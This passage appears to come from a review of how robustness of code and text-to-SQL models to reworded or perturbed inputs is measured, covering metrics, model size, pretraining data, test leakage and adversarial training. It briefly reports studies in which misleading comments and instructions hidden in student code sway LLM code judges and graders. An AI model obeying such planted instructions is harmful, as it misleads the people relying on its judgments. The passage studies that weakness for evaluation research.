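The two correlations near 1 provide little evidence about robustness, because accuracy largely determines both measures. A model that fails the original prompt will rarely succeed on dozens of altered versions of it. Robust Pass can exceed standard accuracy, since the original prompt is not one of the versions, but in practice standard accuracy limits it. If every one of the nine models had a Robust Pass score equal to 40% of its standard accuracy, they would all be equally robust in relative terms, yet the correlation between the two measures would be exactly 1.

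Robust Relative rises with accuracy for a similar reason: a model can lose only problems it solved in their original form. GPT-J solved 20 of the 164 originals, so it could lose at most 20. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 but passed every version of only 21 problems, so it lost at least 29. A weak model has more unsolved problems that it could gain, but it seldom solves a problem in any wording. GPT-J had only 18 changed outcomes in total, compared with 58 for CodeGen-16B-mono.

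The fraction of its score that a model keeps after rewording is a better measure, but it can rise with accuracy even when sensitivity to wording stays the same. Suppose tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100, a model solves every task below its ability, and rewording makes every task 10 points harder. A model with an ability of 30 falls from 30% to 20% and keeps two thirds of its score. A model with an ability of 80 falls from 80% to 70% and keeps 88%. Rewording makes the tasks harder by the same amount for both models, but a smaller share of the tasks the stronger model solves are near the limit of its ability.

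The gap in this example is 10 points for both models. If every model instead kept the same share of its right answers and corrected the same share of its wrong ones, more accurate models would have larger gaps. What counts as equal robustness therefore depends on how rewording makes tasks harder, which can't be determined without data.

### Few models, many of them related

Only the two moderate correlations, 0.50 and 0.67, might be meaningful, and they are based on very few models. If the rankings of seven parsers were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.50 in either direction would still appear about 27% of the time. The 0.50 correlation also depends heavily on individual parsers, falling to 0.20 without PICARD and rising to 0.66 without RAT-SQL.

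Five of the seven parsers, including PICARD, are also versions of T5. Among these five, the correlation between accuracy and the fraction kept is 1. All the disagreement between the two measures involves RAT-SQL and SmBoP, which have different designs. Related models share training data and much of their design, so five of them provide far less evidence than five models built independently. The perfect correlation among the T5 parsers may not hold for parsers in general.

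Six of the nine code generators likewise belong to the CodeGen family, and the positive correlation between accuracy and the fraction kept depends entirely on the three weakest models. The correlation drops from 0.67 to −0.14 without InCoder-1B, GPT-J and CodeGen-2B-multi, which passed every version of only 4, 6 and 8 problems respectively. With all nine models, the correlations for the other HumanEval categories are also positive, at 0.46 for function names, 0.32 for syntax and 0.50 for format. However, they come from the same models and the same 164 problems, so they do not independently confirm the result.

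### A stability score for fourteen code models

*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. A language model rewrote each HumanEval prompt as programmers with different moods and personalities might write it, such as a frustrated beginner or a confident expert. It made 30 variants of each prompt at each of three strengths, labelled 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 14,760 variants in total.

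Each tested model wrote 16 programs per prompt. The prompt's score, $\text{Acc}(p)$, is the share of passing programs, with more weight on those that the model considered more probable. If $V_d^p$ is the set of variants of prompt $p$ at strength $d$, the prompt's "elasticity" is

$$E(p,d) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V_d^p|}\sum_{v \in V_d^p}\left|\text{Acc}(p) - \text{Acc}(v)\right|.$$

It is 1 if none of the variants changes the score. Averaging over prompts gives $\mathcal{E}(d)$, and the three strengths then combine into one stability score:

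$$\text{AUC-E} = \frac{\mathcal{E}(0.1) + 4\,\mathcal{E}(0.2) + \mathcal{E}(0.3)}{9}.$$

Ma and colleagues describe this as a scale from 0 to 1, but a perfectly stable model would score only 6/9, or 0.667. The error does not affect the ranking. The published scores run from about 0.40 to 0.646, so the most stable model is very close to the true maximum.

The correlation between this score and pass@1 was −0.433, with $p = 0.122$. If accuracy and stability were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear among 14 models about 12% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, and Ma and colleagues conclude that performance and stability are largely "decoupled".

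That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no relation. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.875 to 0.249, so the data are also compatible with a strong tendency for more accurate models to be less stable, or a weak tendency in the other direction. With 14 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.54 in absolute value to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

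Ma and colleagues also point out that the models are spread almost evenly over the four combinations of high or low accuracy and high or low stability. This shows that an accurate model can be fairly stable, but it is weak evidence against a relation between accuracy and stability, because a moderate negative correlation would also leave some models in each group.

The stability score favours models that rarely succeed, so −0.433 is not evidence that better models are more fragile either. The lowest pass@1 in the study was 0.029. If a model with that average failed every reworded prompt, its pass@1 would change by only 0.029 on average, giving an elasticity of 0.971 and an AUC-E of 0.647. Even after losing all its accuracy, the model would match the highest stability score in the study, the 0.646 of Qwen-1.5B. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had one of the lowest stability scores, had a pass@1 of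 0.820 and so could fall much further.

### Cases where the less accurate model held up better

Wu and colleagues compared large language models with smaller models trained for the benchmark's task. The smaller models had higher BLEU scores on clean code, but the large ones generally lost a smaller share of their scores under attack, except when the attack changed function signatures. Training on a dataset teaches a model the dataset's usual phrasing, and matching that phrasing raises BLEU scores. Some of the smaller models' advantage on clean code may therefore have come from familiarity with the dataset, and that advantage is easily lost when the input changes.

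*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) reports that rewording coding problems lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by up to 68%, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed by less than 5%. However, the largest loss came from adding distracting constraints, which the paper classes among the rewrites that preserve meaning poorly, so a model that followed them might have been solving a different problem. The paper also defines robustness as the standard deviation of performance across rewrites, which would be zero for a model that always failed.

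Results are more mixed for models that judge code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs were correct, then asked again after adding comments or making other changes that did not affect what the programs did. The next table covers four of these models on programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Accuracy is the average over correct and incorrect programs, and each shift is the average size of the change in accuracy, whether up or down, in percentage points. These averages are calculated from the published results for each language.

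| Judge | Original accuracy | Shift from "correct code" | Shift from false task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.7% | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3% | 25.6 | 18.4 |

The least accurate judge was the most easily swayed by a comment declaring the program correct. When comments misdescribed the program's task, the most accurate judge was swayed most, though only slightly more than Gemini and Claude. Four judges are too few for a general conclusion, but these results show that the robustness ranking can change with the perturbation.

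Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this effect. The false task descriptions made GPT-4o more likely to call any program wrong. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 61% on correct programs but rose from 60% to 77% on incorrect ones, so its overall accuracy fell by only four points.

*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) concludes that instructions hidden in student code misled more capable grading models more often. However, the most easily misled of the nine models had only eight billion parameters.

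### Comparing models on tasks they all solve

One way to make the comparison fairer is to use only tasks that every model solves before perturbation. All the models then start at 100% accuracy, so the largest possible drop is the same for each.

If the models sample their answers, a weak model may have solved some of the shared tasks by luck, and it would fail several of them if run again on the original prompts. Only failures beyond those in such a rerun therefore count against its robustness.

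The weakest model limits the number of tasks that every model solved. InCoder-1B solved 17 HumanEval problems, so the nine models in *ReCode* can have at most 17 solved problems in common. Comparing two similarly accurate models at a time leaves more tasks. Suppose two models both solve 60 tasks, and after rewording, the first model alone fails 14 of them and the second alone fails 6. If both models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11.5% of the time. Even a pairwise comparison may therefore need hundreds of tasks that both models solved.

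Tasks that weaker models also solve are likely to be the easier ones. A stronger model may be very stable on these tasks but fragile on the harder ones that only it can solve, and those may be the reason for choosing it.

### Distance from the trend line

A method from image classification uses all the tasks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. It treats standard accuracy as a confounder because standard accuracy affects accuracy on a changed test set, which makes robustness hard to measure.

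Their solution is to plot accuracy on the changed set against standard accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a line. The line gives $\beta(A)$, the accuracy to expect on the changed set from a model with standard accuracy $A$. A model's "effective robustness" is its distance above or below that expectation:

$$\text{effective robustness} = P - \beta(A),$$

where $P$ is its actual accuracy on the changed set. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy $a$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because a straight line in ordinary percentages could predict scores above 100% or below zero.

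The line fit the results of 78 ordinary models very closely on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set. More accurate models consistently did better on the new images, but hardly any better than the line predicted. They therefore give more correct answers on changed inputs, but on the log-odds scale they need not have any special resistance to the change.

The same calculation can be applied to the text-to-SQL results in *Dr.Spider*. For each of the five T5 parsers, the odds of a correct answer after the changes were between 0.58 and 0.61 times the odds before them. The fraction of accuracy kept rose from 75% for T5-Base to 86% for PICARD, but the changes lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by almost the same amount for both. RAT-SQL was about 7 points below a line fitted to the T5 parsers, and SmBoP about 4 points below. By this measure, the T5 parsers were about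 equally robust, and the other two were less robust than their accuracy would suggest.

Five related parsers are far too few to establish the line for text-to-SQL models in general. Because the line is fitted only to T5 models, it also can't show whether RAT-SQL and SmBoP are unusually fragile or T5 is unusually robust. Convincing evidence would require dozens of models from different developers, all tested on the same original and perturbed items.

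Being above the line is also not enough to recommend a model. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained on adversarial images were on average 6.7 points above the line in a test using neighbouring video frames. But for one common design, ResNet-50, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models' standard accuracy had dropped so far that even this poor result was above what the line predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a treatment improves accuracy on the changed set.

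Finally, the way testers choose the changed items can make the relationship between accuracy and robustness nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. Prompts that an attacker found by searching for one code model's failures could have a similar effect, and would make that model look unusually fragile. Random or rule-based perturbations avoid this problem, as does running a separate search of equal strength against every model.

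## The effects of model size and pretraining data

Models from different developers differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them cannot show which difference made one more robust than another. Size is the easiest to isolate, because developers often release one model in several sizes trained in much the same way. Controlled comparisons of pretraining data are rarer, since few developers train two otherwise identical models on different data.

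### Three sizes of T5

Google pretrained T5, a general language model, on one large collection of web text and released it in several sizes. Chang and colleagues trained three of these on Spider's training questions and ran them on the 17 test sets of *Dr.Spider*:

| | T5-Base | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
| Accuracy before the changes | 54.3% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
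| Accuracy after the changes | 40.6% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| Fraction kept | 74.8% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 66.9% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

Both the fraction kept and robust accuracy rise with model size, and Chang and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models are one way to make parsers more robust. But most of the improvement came between T5-Base and T5-Large. T5-Large has 3.5 times as many parameters as T5-Base and had higher robust accuracy on 16 of the 17 test sets. T5-3B has about four times as many parameters as T5-Large, but beat it on only 12 sets and by 2.1 points on average.

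The sets on which T5-3B did worse than T5-Large include the two that depend most on stored values. Its robust accuracy was 52.5% on value synonyms, against 55.2% for T5-Large, and 68.7% on columns implied by a value, against 70.8%. These declines are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Value matching raised T5-3B's accuracy on the same two sets by about 10 points, so showing the model how the database spells a value seems to help more than adding parameters.

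For reworded questions, the benefit of size disappears when models are compared by their odds of answering correctly instead of the fraction of accuracy they keep. On the nine sets of reworded questions, rewording multiplied these odds by 0.58 for T5-Base, 0.59 for T5-Large and 0.57 for T5-3B. By this measure, rewording hurt all three parsers about equally, and the larger ones answered more reworded questions correctly only because they were better parsers to begin with.

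Abbreviated column names, the largest of the test sets, are the clearest exception. The corresponding ratios there rose steadily, from 0.37 to 0.41 to 0.53. A model needs some knowledge of how people abbreviate to read `rank_pts` as "ranking points", and a larger model may retain more of that knowledge from pretraining.

### CodeGen and the suggestion of overfitting

CodeGen, from Salesforce, comes in sizes of 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters. Each has a "multi" version for several programming languages and a "mono" version specialised in Python. InCoder, from Meta, comes in two sizes. The next table averages the results of *ReCode* for each model, with equal weight on its two benchmarks and on the four kinds of prompt change:

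| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 35.0% | 17.0% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 41.9% | 17.4% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 45.8% | 21.7% | 51.1% | 36.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 22.7% | 8.6% | 61.9% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 27.8% | 10.3% | 62.3% | 28.2% |
| CodeGen-16B-multi | 30.1% | 11.9% | 58.8% | 29.8% |
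| InCoder-1B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 70.2% | 19.5% |
| InCoder-6B | 24.2% | 8.4% | 63.6% | 26.7% |

Wang and colleagues give slightly different averages for the mono models, reporting that Robust Pass rose from 0.174 to 0.217 and Robust Relative from 27.90% to 35.91% between the 2B and 16B versions. Their 0.174 matches the average for the 6B model, so it may be a mistake. Both measures rise with either set of averages.

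Robust Pass rises with model size in all three families, so larger models do better in the worst case. Robust Relative also rises, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models "may risk overfitting". A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new inputs.

The rise in Robust Relative is weak evidence of that, because the measure tends to rise with accuracy anyway. Standard accuracy minus Robust Pass, a rough count of the losses, grew from 18.1 points for CodeGen-2B-mono to 24.1 points for CodeGen-16B-mono. This increase accounts for six points of the seven-point rise in Robust Relative.

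Wang and colleagues justify the suggestion of overfitting by pointing to large relative drops in performance. But Robust Drop, which measures relative drop, hardly changed between the smallest and largest mono models and fell in the other two families. The larger models scored higher and lost a similar or smaller share of their scores. A better test for overfitting would count the tasks that a small model solves in every version but a larger one solves only in the original wording. Average scores don't show how many such tasks there are.

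The 6B mono model looks fragile. Its standard accuracy was 6.9 points higher than the 2B model's, but its Robust Pass was only 0.4 points higher. Changes to code format account for most of this fragility. On MBPP, they lowered the 2B model's score by 26.0%, the 6B model's by 46.1% and the 16B model's by 29.3%, and the pattern on HumanEval is the same. The 6B model's particular sensitivity to blank lines and tabs may come from chance differences between training runs, since its size seems unlikely to explain it. A task counts as solved only if the model handles every format change, so one weakness of this kind would be enough to cause the large drop.

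Higher accuracy on the original prompts also did not always mean higher accuracy on the altered ones. On MBPP docstrings, standard accuracy rose from 19.1% for CodeGen-2B-multi to 24.1% for CodeGen-16B-multi, a gain of about 49 tasks. Robust Pass, which counts only tasks solved under the full set of rewordings, fell from 5.0% to 4.5%.

### Larger Llama models and a very stable small one

Results from newer models also suggest that the benefit of size levels off. In the tests by Safarzadeh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B kept 68% of its original accuracy after paraphrasing, while Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B each kept 87%. The 405B model was slightly more accurate than the 70B model.

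This comparison is less controlled than the one for T5, because each Llama model answered its own set of paraphrases. The 70B model also belongs to a later release than the other two, and better training could have made up for its smaller size. Testing models from a single release on the same paraphrases would remove both problems.

Safarzadeh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which they list as an 8B model, although OpenAI has not published its size. In their summary they cite it as a smaller model that suffers disproportionately, but in their discussion they group it with the larger models that generalise better. If the listed size is right, two models with the same number of parameters lost 12.2 and 20.4 points, so something other than size mattered a good deal.

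Ma and colleagues found no steady relationship between size and stability among their 14 code models. The smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, was the most stable, with a stability score of 0.646. CodeLlama-34B scored 0.542, and some of the middle-sized and larger Qwen models scored lower still. The researchers suggest that a small model may have simpler decision boundaries, or may have overfitted less to the phrasing of its training prompts.

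Low accuracy is a simpler explanation, since the stability score favours models that rarely succeed. Ma and colleagues note that the smallest models combined low sensitivity with low pass@1. They also report a highly significant difference in sensitivity between size groups, but that test did not adjust for accuracy, so the difference may largely reflect accuracy.

The effect of size is also hard to isolate within the Qwen family because all but one of its models were distilled. In distillation, a model learns from the output of another, in this case one from DeepSeek. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was accurate but unstable. Differences between it and the distilled 14B model may therefore reflect training as well as size.

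In the 2026 test on network operators' requests, the smaller Gemma 4 model lost more accuracy than the larger one when requests were reworded and the prompt contained examples, but size made no obvious difference among the Qwen3.5 models.

### Three training sets at six billion parameters

Wang and colleagues also compared CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J at a nominal size of six billion parameters. CodeGen had the highest Robust Pass, which they attribute to a more diverse pretraining corpus. But it did worse on Robust Drop and Robust Relative, so they suggest it may rely on spurious features of its data.

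The published values of Robust Drop only partly support this. Lower values are better:

| Benchmark and change | CodeGen-6B-mono | CodeGen-6B-multi | InCoder-6B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, docstring | 60.5% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval, function name | 44.2% | 40.6% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval, syntax | 70.6% | 70.0% | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval, format | 47.1% | 46.7% | 47.2% | 58.5% |
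| MBPP, docstring | 59.4% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| MBPP, function name | 30.4% | 50.2% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| MBPP, syntax | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| MBPP, format | 46.1% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 54.4% |

In all four categories on MBPP, CodeGen-6B-mono had the smallest drop and CodeGen-6B-multi had the second smallest. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues describe. Their description does fit the HumanEval results for docstrings and function names, where InCoder-6B had a smaller drop than either CodeGen model.

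The HumanEval differences rest on very few tasks. InCoder-6B solved 25 of the original problems from their docstrings and passed every docstring version of 11, while CodeGen-6B-mono solved 43 and passed every version of 17. If InCoder-6B had passed every version of 10 problems instead of 11, the two models would have had almost the same percentage drop. The MBPP differences are far too large to be chance. CodeGen-6B-mono solved 352 tasks and passed every docstring version of 143, while InCoder-6B solved 194 and passed every version of 30, and GPT-J solved 130 and passed every version of 13.

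CodeGen had a higher Robust Relative than the other two models, but this follows from its higher accuracy, as did the increase with size, so it is not separate evidence of spurious features.

Some of CodeGen's advantage in Robust Drop on MBPP could also come from higher accuracy alone. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces this problem. From MBPP docstrings, CodeGen-2B-multi solved 19.1% of tasks and InCoder-6B solved 19.9%. CodeGen-2B-multi passed every altered version of 49 tasks, while InCoder-6B did so for only 30, despite having three times as many parameters. On HumanEval, where the two were again close in accuracy, InCoder-6B did better, passing every altered version of 11 problems, compared with 8 for CodeGen-2B-multi. The MBPP result is based on more tasks, but which model was more robust depended on the benchmark.

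Even a consistent advantage for CodeGen over GPT-J would not show that more diverse training data caused it. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text with some code. CodeGen was trained on the Pile and then on much more code. This made its training data more varied, but it also provided many more examples of code, which alone could explain its higher scores.

InCoder also differs in that its developers trained it both to continue a program from left to right and to fill gaps in the middle, while *ReCode* tests only left-to-right generation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the models may differ somewhat in architecture, and they leave separating the causes to future work.

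### More training on Python

The two versions of CodeGen make a better comparison because they have the same architecture and sizes and share most of their training. The multi version was trained on code in six languages, and the mono version is the multi version after further training on Python alone.

This extra Python data clearly improved worst-case accuracy. Across three sizes, two benchmarks and four kinds of change, the mono version had the higher Robust Pass in all 24 comparisons. The benefit for the share of accuracy kept again depended on the benchmark. The mono version had the smaller Robust Drop in all 12 comparisons on MBPP, but in only 7 of 12 on HumanEval.

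Pretraining data had a larger effect than model size. CodeGen-2B-mono, whose training was more relevant, had a higher Robust Pass on altered prompts than CodeGen-16B-multi, which has eight times as many parameters. This was true in all eight combinations of benchmark and prompt change, with an average of 17.0% against 11.9%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a diverse corpus improves robustness, since the last stage of training contained only one language. A closer match between the training data and the test seems to have mattered more than diversity here. Every task in *ReCode* is in Python, and a model trained on several programming languages might well look more robust on altered Java or C++ prompts.

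The mono version was also trained on more tokens, so its advantage may come partly from the extra training rather than from the additional data being Python. Continuing to train the multi version for equally long on its original mixture of languages would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training alone.

### Pretraining on tables

*Dr.Spider* allows a similar comparison between two text-to-SQL parsers, RAT-SQL and GraPPa. RAT-SQL encodes questions and schemas with BERT. GraPPa uses the same kind of decoder, but its encoder starts from RoBERTa, a model much like BERT that was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The encoder is then trained further on synthetic pairs of questions and tables.

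Across all the changes, exact-match accuracy fell from 67.5% to 51.4% for RAT-SQL and from 73.5% to 58.0% for GraPPa. GraPPa also had higher robust accuracy, at 77.1% against 72.2%. But the changes roughly halved the odds of a correct query for both parsers, multiplying them by 0.51 for RAT-SQL and 0.50 for GraPPa. Better pretraining, like a larger T5 model, produced a parser that was more accurate both before and after the changes but, measured by odds, no less sensitive to them.

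GraPPa and RAT-SQL differed much more on one test set than on average. When a synonym replaced a value in the question, GraPPa's robust accuracy was 79.0% and RAT-SQL's was 57.7%. Exact match ignores values, so GraPPa must have been much better at choosing the right columns and structure when the value in the question looked unfamiliar. GraPPa's extra pretraining did not help in this way when the database stored its contents in another form, where robust accuracy was 5.5% for GraPPa and 6.5% for RAT-SQL.

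### Codex against a fine-tuned parser

Chang and colleagues also compared PICARD, which they took as the best parser trained on Spider, with Codex, which had much broader pretraining and no fine-tuning on the benchmark. The two were almost equally robust overall, with robust accuracies of 83.0% for PICARD and 81.9% for Codex. This near-tie came from large differences in opposite directions:

| Change | PICARD accuracy | Codex accuracy | PICARD robust accuracy | Codex robust accuracy |
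|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column renamed with synonym | 73.0 → 56.5% | 68.9 → 62.0% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Column name abbreviated | 74.9 → 64.7% | 70.2 → 68.6% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Content stored differently | 88.7 → 43.7% | 78.8 → 51.6% | 49.3% | 62.5% |
| Synonym for a value | 72.5 → 53.0% | 72.1 → 59.9% | 69.2% | 78.6% |
| Column implied by phrasing | 86.9 → 64.9% | 80.8 → 51.1% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| Column implied by an attribute | 58.8 → 56.3% | 68.9 → 46.2% | 82.9% | 64.6% |
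| Other rewording | 79.6 → 78.3% | 76.6 → 69.7% | 96.1% | 87.1% |

Codex was more robust than PICARD to all three kinds of database change, with an average robust accuracy of 80.0% against PICARD's 69.0%. PICARD was more robust to reworded questions, with 82.0% against Codex's 77.3%, and Codex did better on only one of the nine question sets, value synonyms.

Chang and colleagues attribute both results to Codex's training data. Code on GitHub contains many kinds of databases, often with abbreviated column names, so Codex would have been trained on names like `rank_pts`. Codex also learned to write code from docstrings, whose style differs from that of spoken questions, and this might explain its trouble with phrases that only imply a column. Chang and colleagues call this analysis subjective because OpenAI had not published full details of the model.

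The prompt could also explain the database results. Chang and colleagues prompted Codex in a format from Rajkumar and colleagues that gives each table's definition followed by three rows of its data. These rows could show that `is_dog` held only true and false, or that a column of countries contained `USA`. PICARD received a stored value only when a string search matched it to the question. The sample rows would help with all three database changes and with value synonyms, which are the four categories in the table where Codex did better. Running Codex with only the table definitions would show how much of its advantage came from pretraining.

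PICARD's advantage on questions may likewise come from having learned Spider's conventions in training. When a question changes from "show the name of teachers" to "which teachers", it no longer specifies what to return. A parser trained on Spider's queries learns to return the name. A model without that training could reasonably return an identifier, or the name along with other columns, and would then fail on execution accuracy. Some of the 30 points that Codex lost on this test set may therefore come from answers whose format differs from Spider's.

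That explanation is incomplete, because Codex also lost 6.9 points on the other rewordings, which still name the columns, while PICARD lost 1.3. Very broad pretraining evidently did not make Codex fully robust to ordinary changes of phrasing.

### Why the closed models were stable

Zhang and colleagues make a similar appeal to pretraining in their study of changing schemas. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were steadier than four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers conjecture that the closed models had broader exposure in pretraining and stronger internal reasoning about schemas. The table gives the F1 score for choosing the right tables, before any of the open models had trained on altered schemas:

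| Model | Original schema | Tables added | Tables split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 89.8 | 57.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral | 89.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| SQLCoder | 89.7 | 57.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 80.7 |

Extra tables lowered the scores of all four open models by 32 to 35 points, even though their pretraining was very different. Llama 3, which Meta trained on far more text than Code Llama, did slightly worse than the others. If broad pretraining protected a model against extra tables, one would expect the drops to vary among the four.

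The open models had all been fine-tuned on prompts without irrelevant tables, while the closed models had not. Adding irrelevant tables to those prompts recovered nearly all the accuracy Code Llama had lost, with the same pretraining. The closed models therefore probably looked stable under this kind of change because fine-tuning had not taught them the shortcut of joining every table.

The conjecture is more plausible for split tables. Fine-tuning with irrelevant tables lowered Code Llama's score there further, from 72.0 to 67.3. GPT-4 lost only about eight points when tables were split, so broader pretraining or larger size may have helped it identify which part of a split table held the data. But training on a wide range of altered schemas raised Code Llama's score to 81.6, so this ability does not depend on GPT-4's pretraining either.

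A fairer test of the conjecture would treat the open and closed models alike, either by testing the open models without fine-tuning or by giving the closed ones the same fine-tuning on BIRD. If GPT-4 also began to join every table after fine-tuning, pretraining would explain little of the earlier difference.

### When the benchmark is in the training data

Pretraining can also affect these results through leakage, which happens when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Leakage raises accuracy on the original items. Its effect on measured robustness depends on whether the model still matches an item to its training data after the adversarial change.

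Leaked test questions can make a model look either more fragile or more robust without changing its ability. Suppose a model would normally answer 60% of original questions and 50% of reworded ones, keeping 83% of its accuracy, but a random 20% of the originals leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its standard accuracy rises to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$. If the memorised answers don't help with the reworded questions, perturbed accuracy stays at 50%, and the fraction kept falls to 74%. If the model still answers every leaked question correctly after rewording, perturbed accuracy rises to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$, and the fraction kept rises to 88%.

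Which of these happens probably depends on the type of change. A misspelled docstring leaves the function's name and worked examples in place, so a model could still recall the solution. Renaming a column makes a memorised query fail, because the old name no longer exists in the database.

Data leakage matters for the comparison of Codex with PICARD. Spider's development questions had been public since 2018, so Codex's training data may have included them, whereas the altered versions in *Dr.Spider* appeared only later. Such leakage would have made Codex look worse under database changes, so it probably doesn't explain Codex's advantage there, but it could account for some of Codex's losses on reworded questions.

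Leakage could also distort the comparison of code models. EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, shortly before HumanEval and MBPP came out, so GPT-J cannot have trained on either. CodeGen and InCoder appeared in 2022, after both benchmarks. Their higher scores need not involve leakage, but their release dates do not rule it out.

Comparing model sizes within a family does not remove the problem of leaked test data. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so a leak that does little for a 2B model may noticeably raise the score of a 16B model. The effect of memorisation would then look like a benefit of size. The simplest protection is to use new test problems written after the models finished training.

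### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train models specifically for the comparison. One design would independently vary the number of parameters, the mixture of data and the number of training tokens. Two settings for each would give eight models, all with the same architecture. The two data mixtures might be Python alone and an even blend of several languages.

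Training each combination three times from different random starting points gives 24 models. The repetitions are necessary to tell a real effect from chance variation in a single run, which may be why CodeGen-6B-mono was so sensitive to format. They also triple the training compute, so the models would probably have to be small, and the test tasks easy enough for small models to solve.

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage by introducing it deliberately. Before each training run, they would choose half of the test problems at random and add them, with solutions, to the training data. Comparing each model's standard and robust accuracy on the leaked and clean problems would show how much leakage affects each measure, and whether the effect is greater in larger models. Only the clean problems would count towards the comparisons of model size and pretraining data.

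The test would need far more tasks than HumanEval provides. Suppose one model's true robust accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%. If the models were tested on separate sets of tasks, the study would need about 900 originally solved tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. CodeGen-6B-mono solved 43 HumanEval problems from their docstrings. Testing all the models on the same tasks would lower the requirement, but almost certainly not to 43.

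Finally, the study would test every model both before and after identical fine-tuning. The tests before fine-tuning are needed because, in the comparison of GPT-4 with Code Llama, a shortcut learned in fine-tuning looked like a weakness of pretraining. Testing again afterward would show whether the benefits of a larger model or a better corpus survive the training that developers usually add before they put a parser into use.

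## Training and prompting for robustness, and the cost in accuracy

Adversarial training aims to make a model more robust by training it on perturbed inputs with their correct answers. In image classification, this often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the loss grew with the strength of the perturbations, even when the training data also included ordinary images. They argue that some loss may be inevitable, because a classifier can gain accuracy from features that an attacker can flip.

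### A feature the attacker can flip

Their argument uses an artificial task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Suppose $p = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $d = 100$. A single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and their average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The attack cannot change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 90% accuracy with or without it.

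No classifier can have both advantages. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can reach at most 9% under attack. An ordinary input whose strong feature $x_1$ is misleading looks just like an attacked input whose $x_1$ is correct, so a classifier has to rely on the weak features to be accurate and on $x_1$ to be robust.

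Stutz and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples under their definition. With the numbers above, a typical attacked input from class $+1$ is about seven million times as likely to belong to class $-1$ as to class $+1$, judging by the ordinary data. It is therefore debatable whether its correct label is still $+1$. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

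### Meaning-preserving changes and limited data

Huang and colleagues' definition removes this conflict for semantic parsers. A perturbation counts only if an ideal parser returns the same logical form for the original and perturbed questions, so that parser has perfect standard and perturbed accuracy. The attack on the weak features is more like replacing "smallest" with "largest" and still expecting the old query. Changes that preserve meaning do not force a trade-off, though a conflict can return when a wording is ambiguous.

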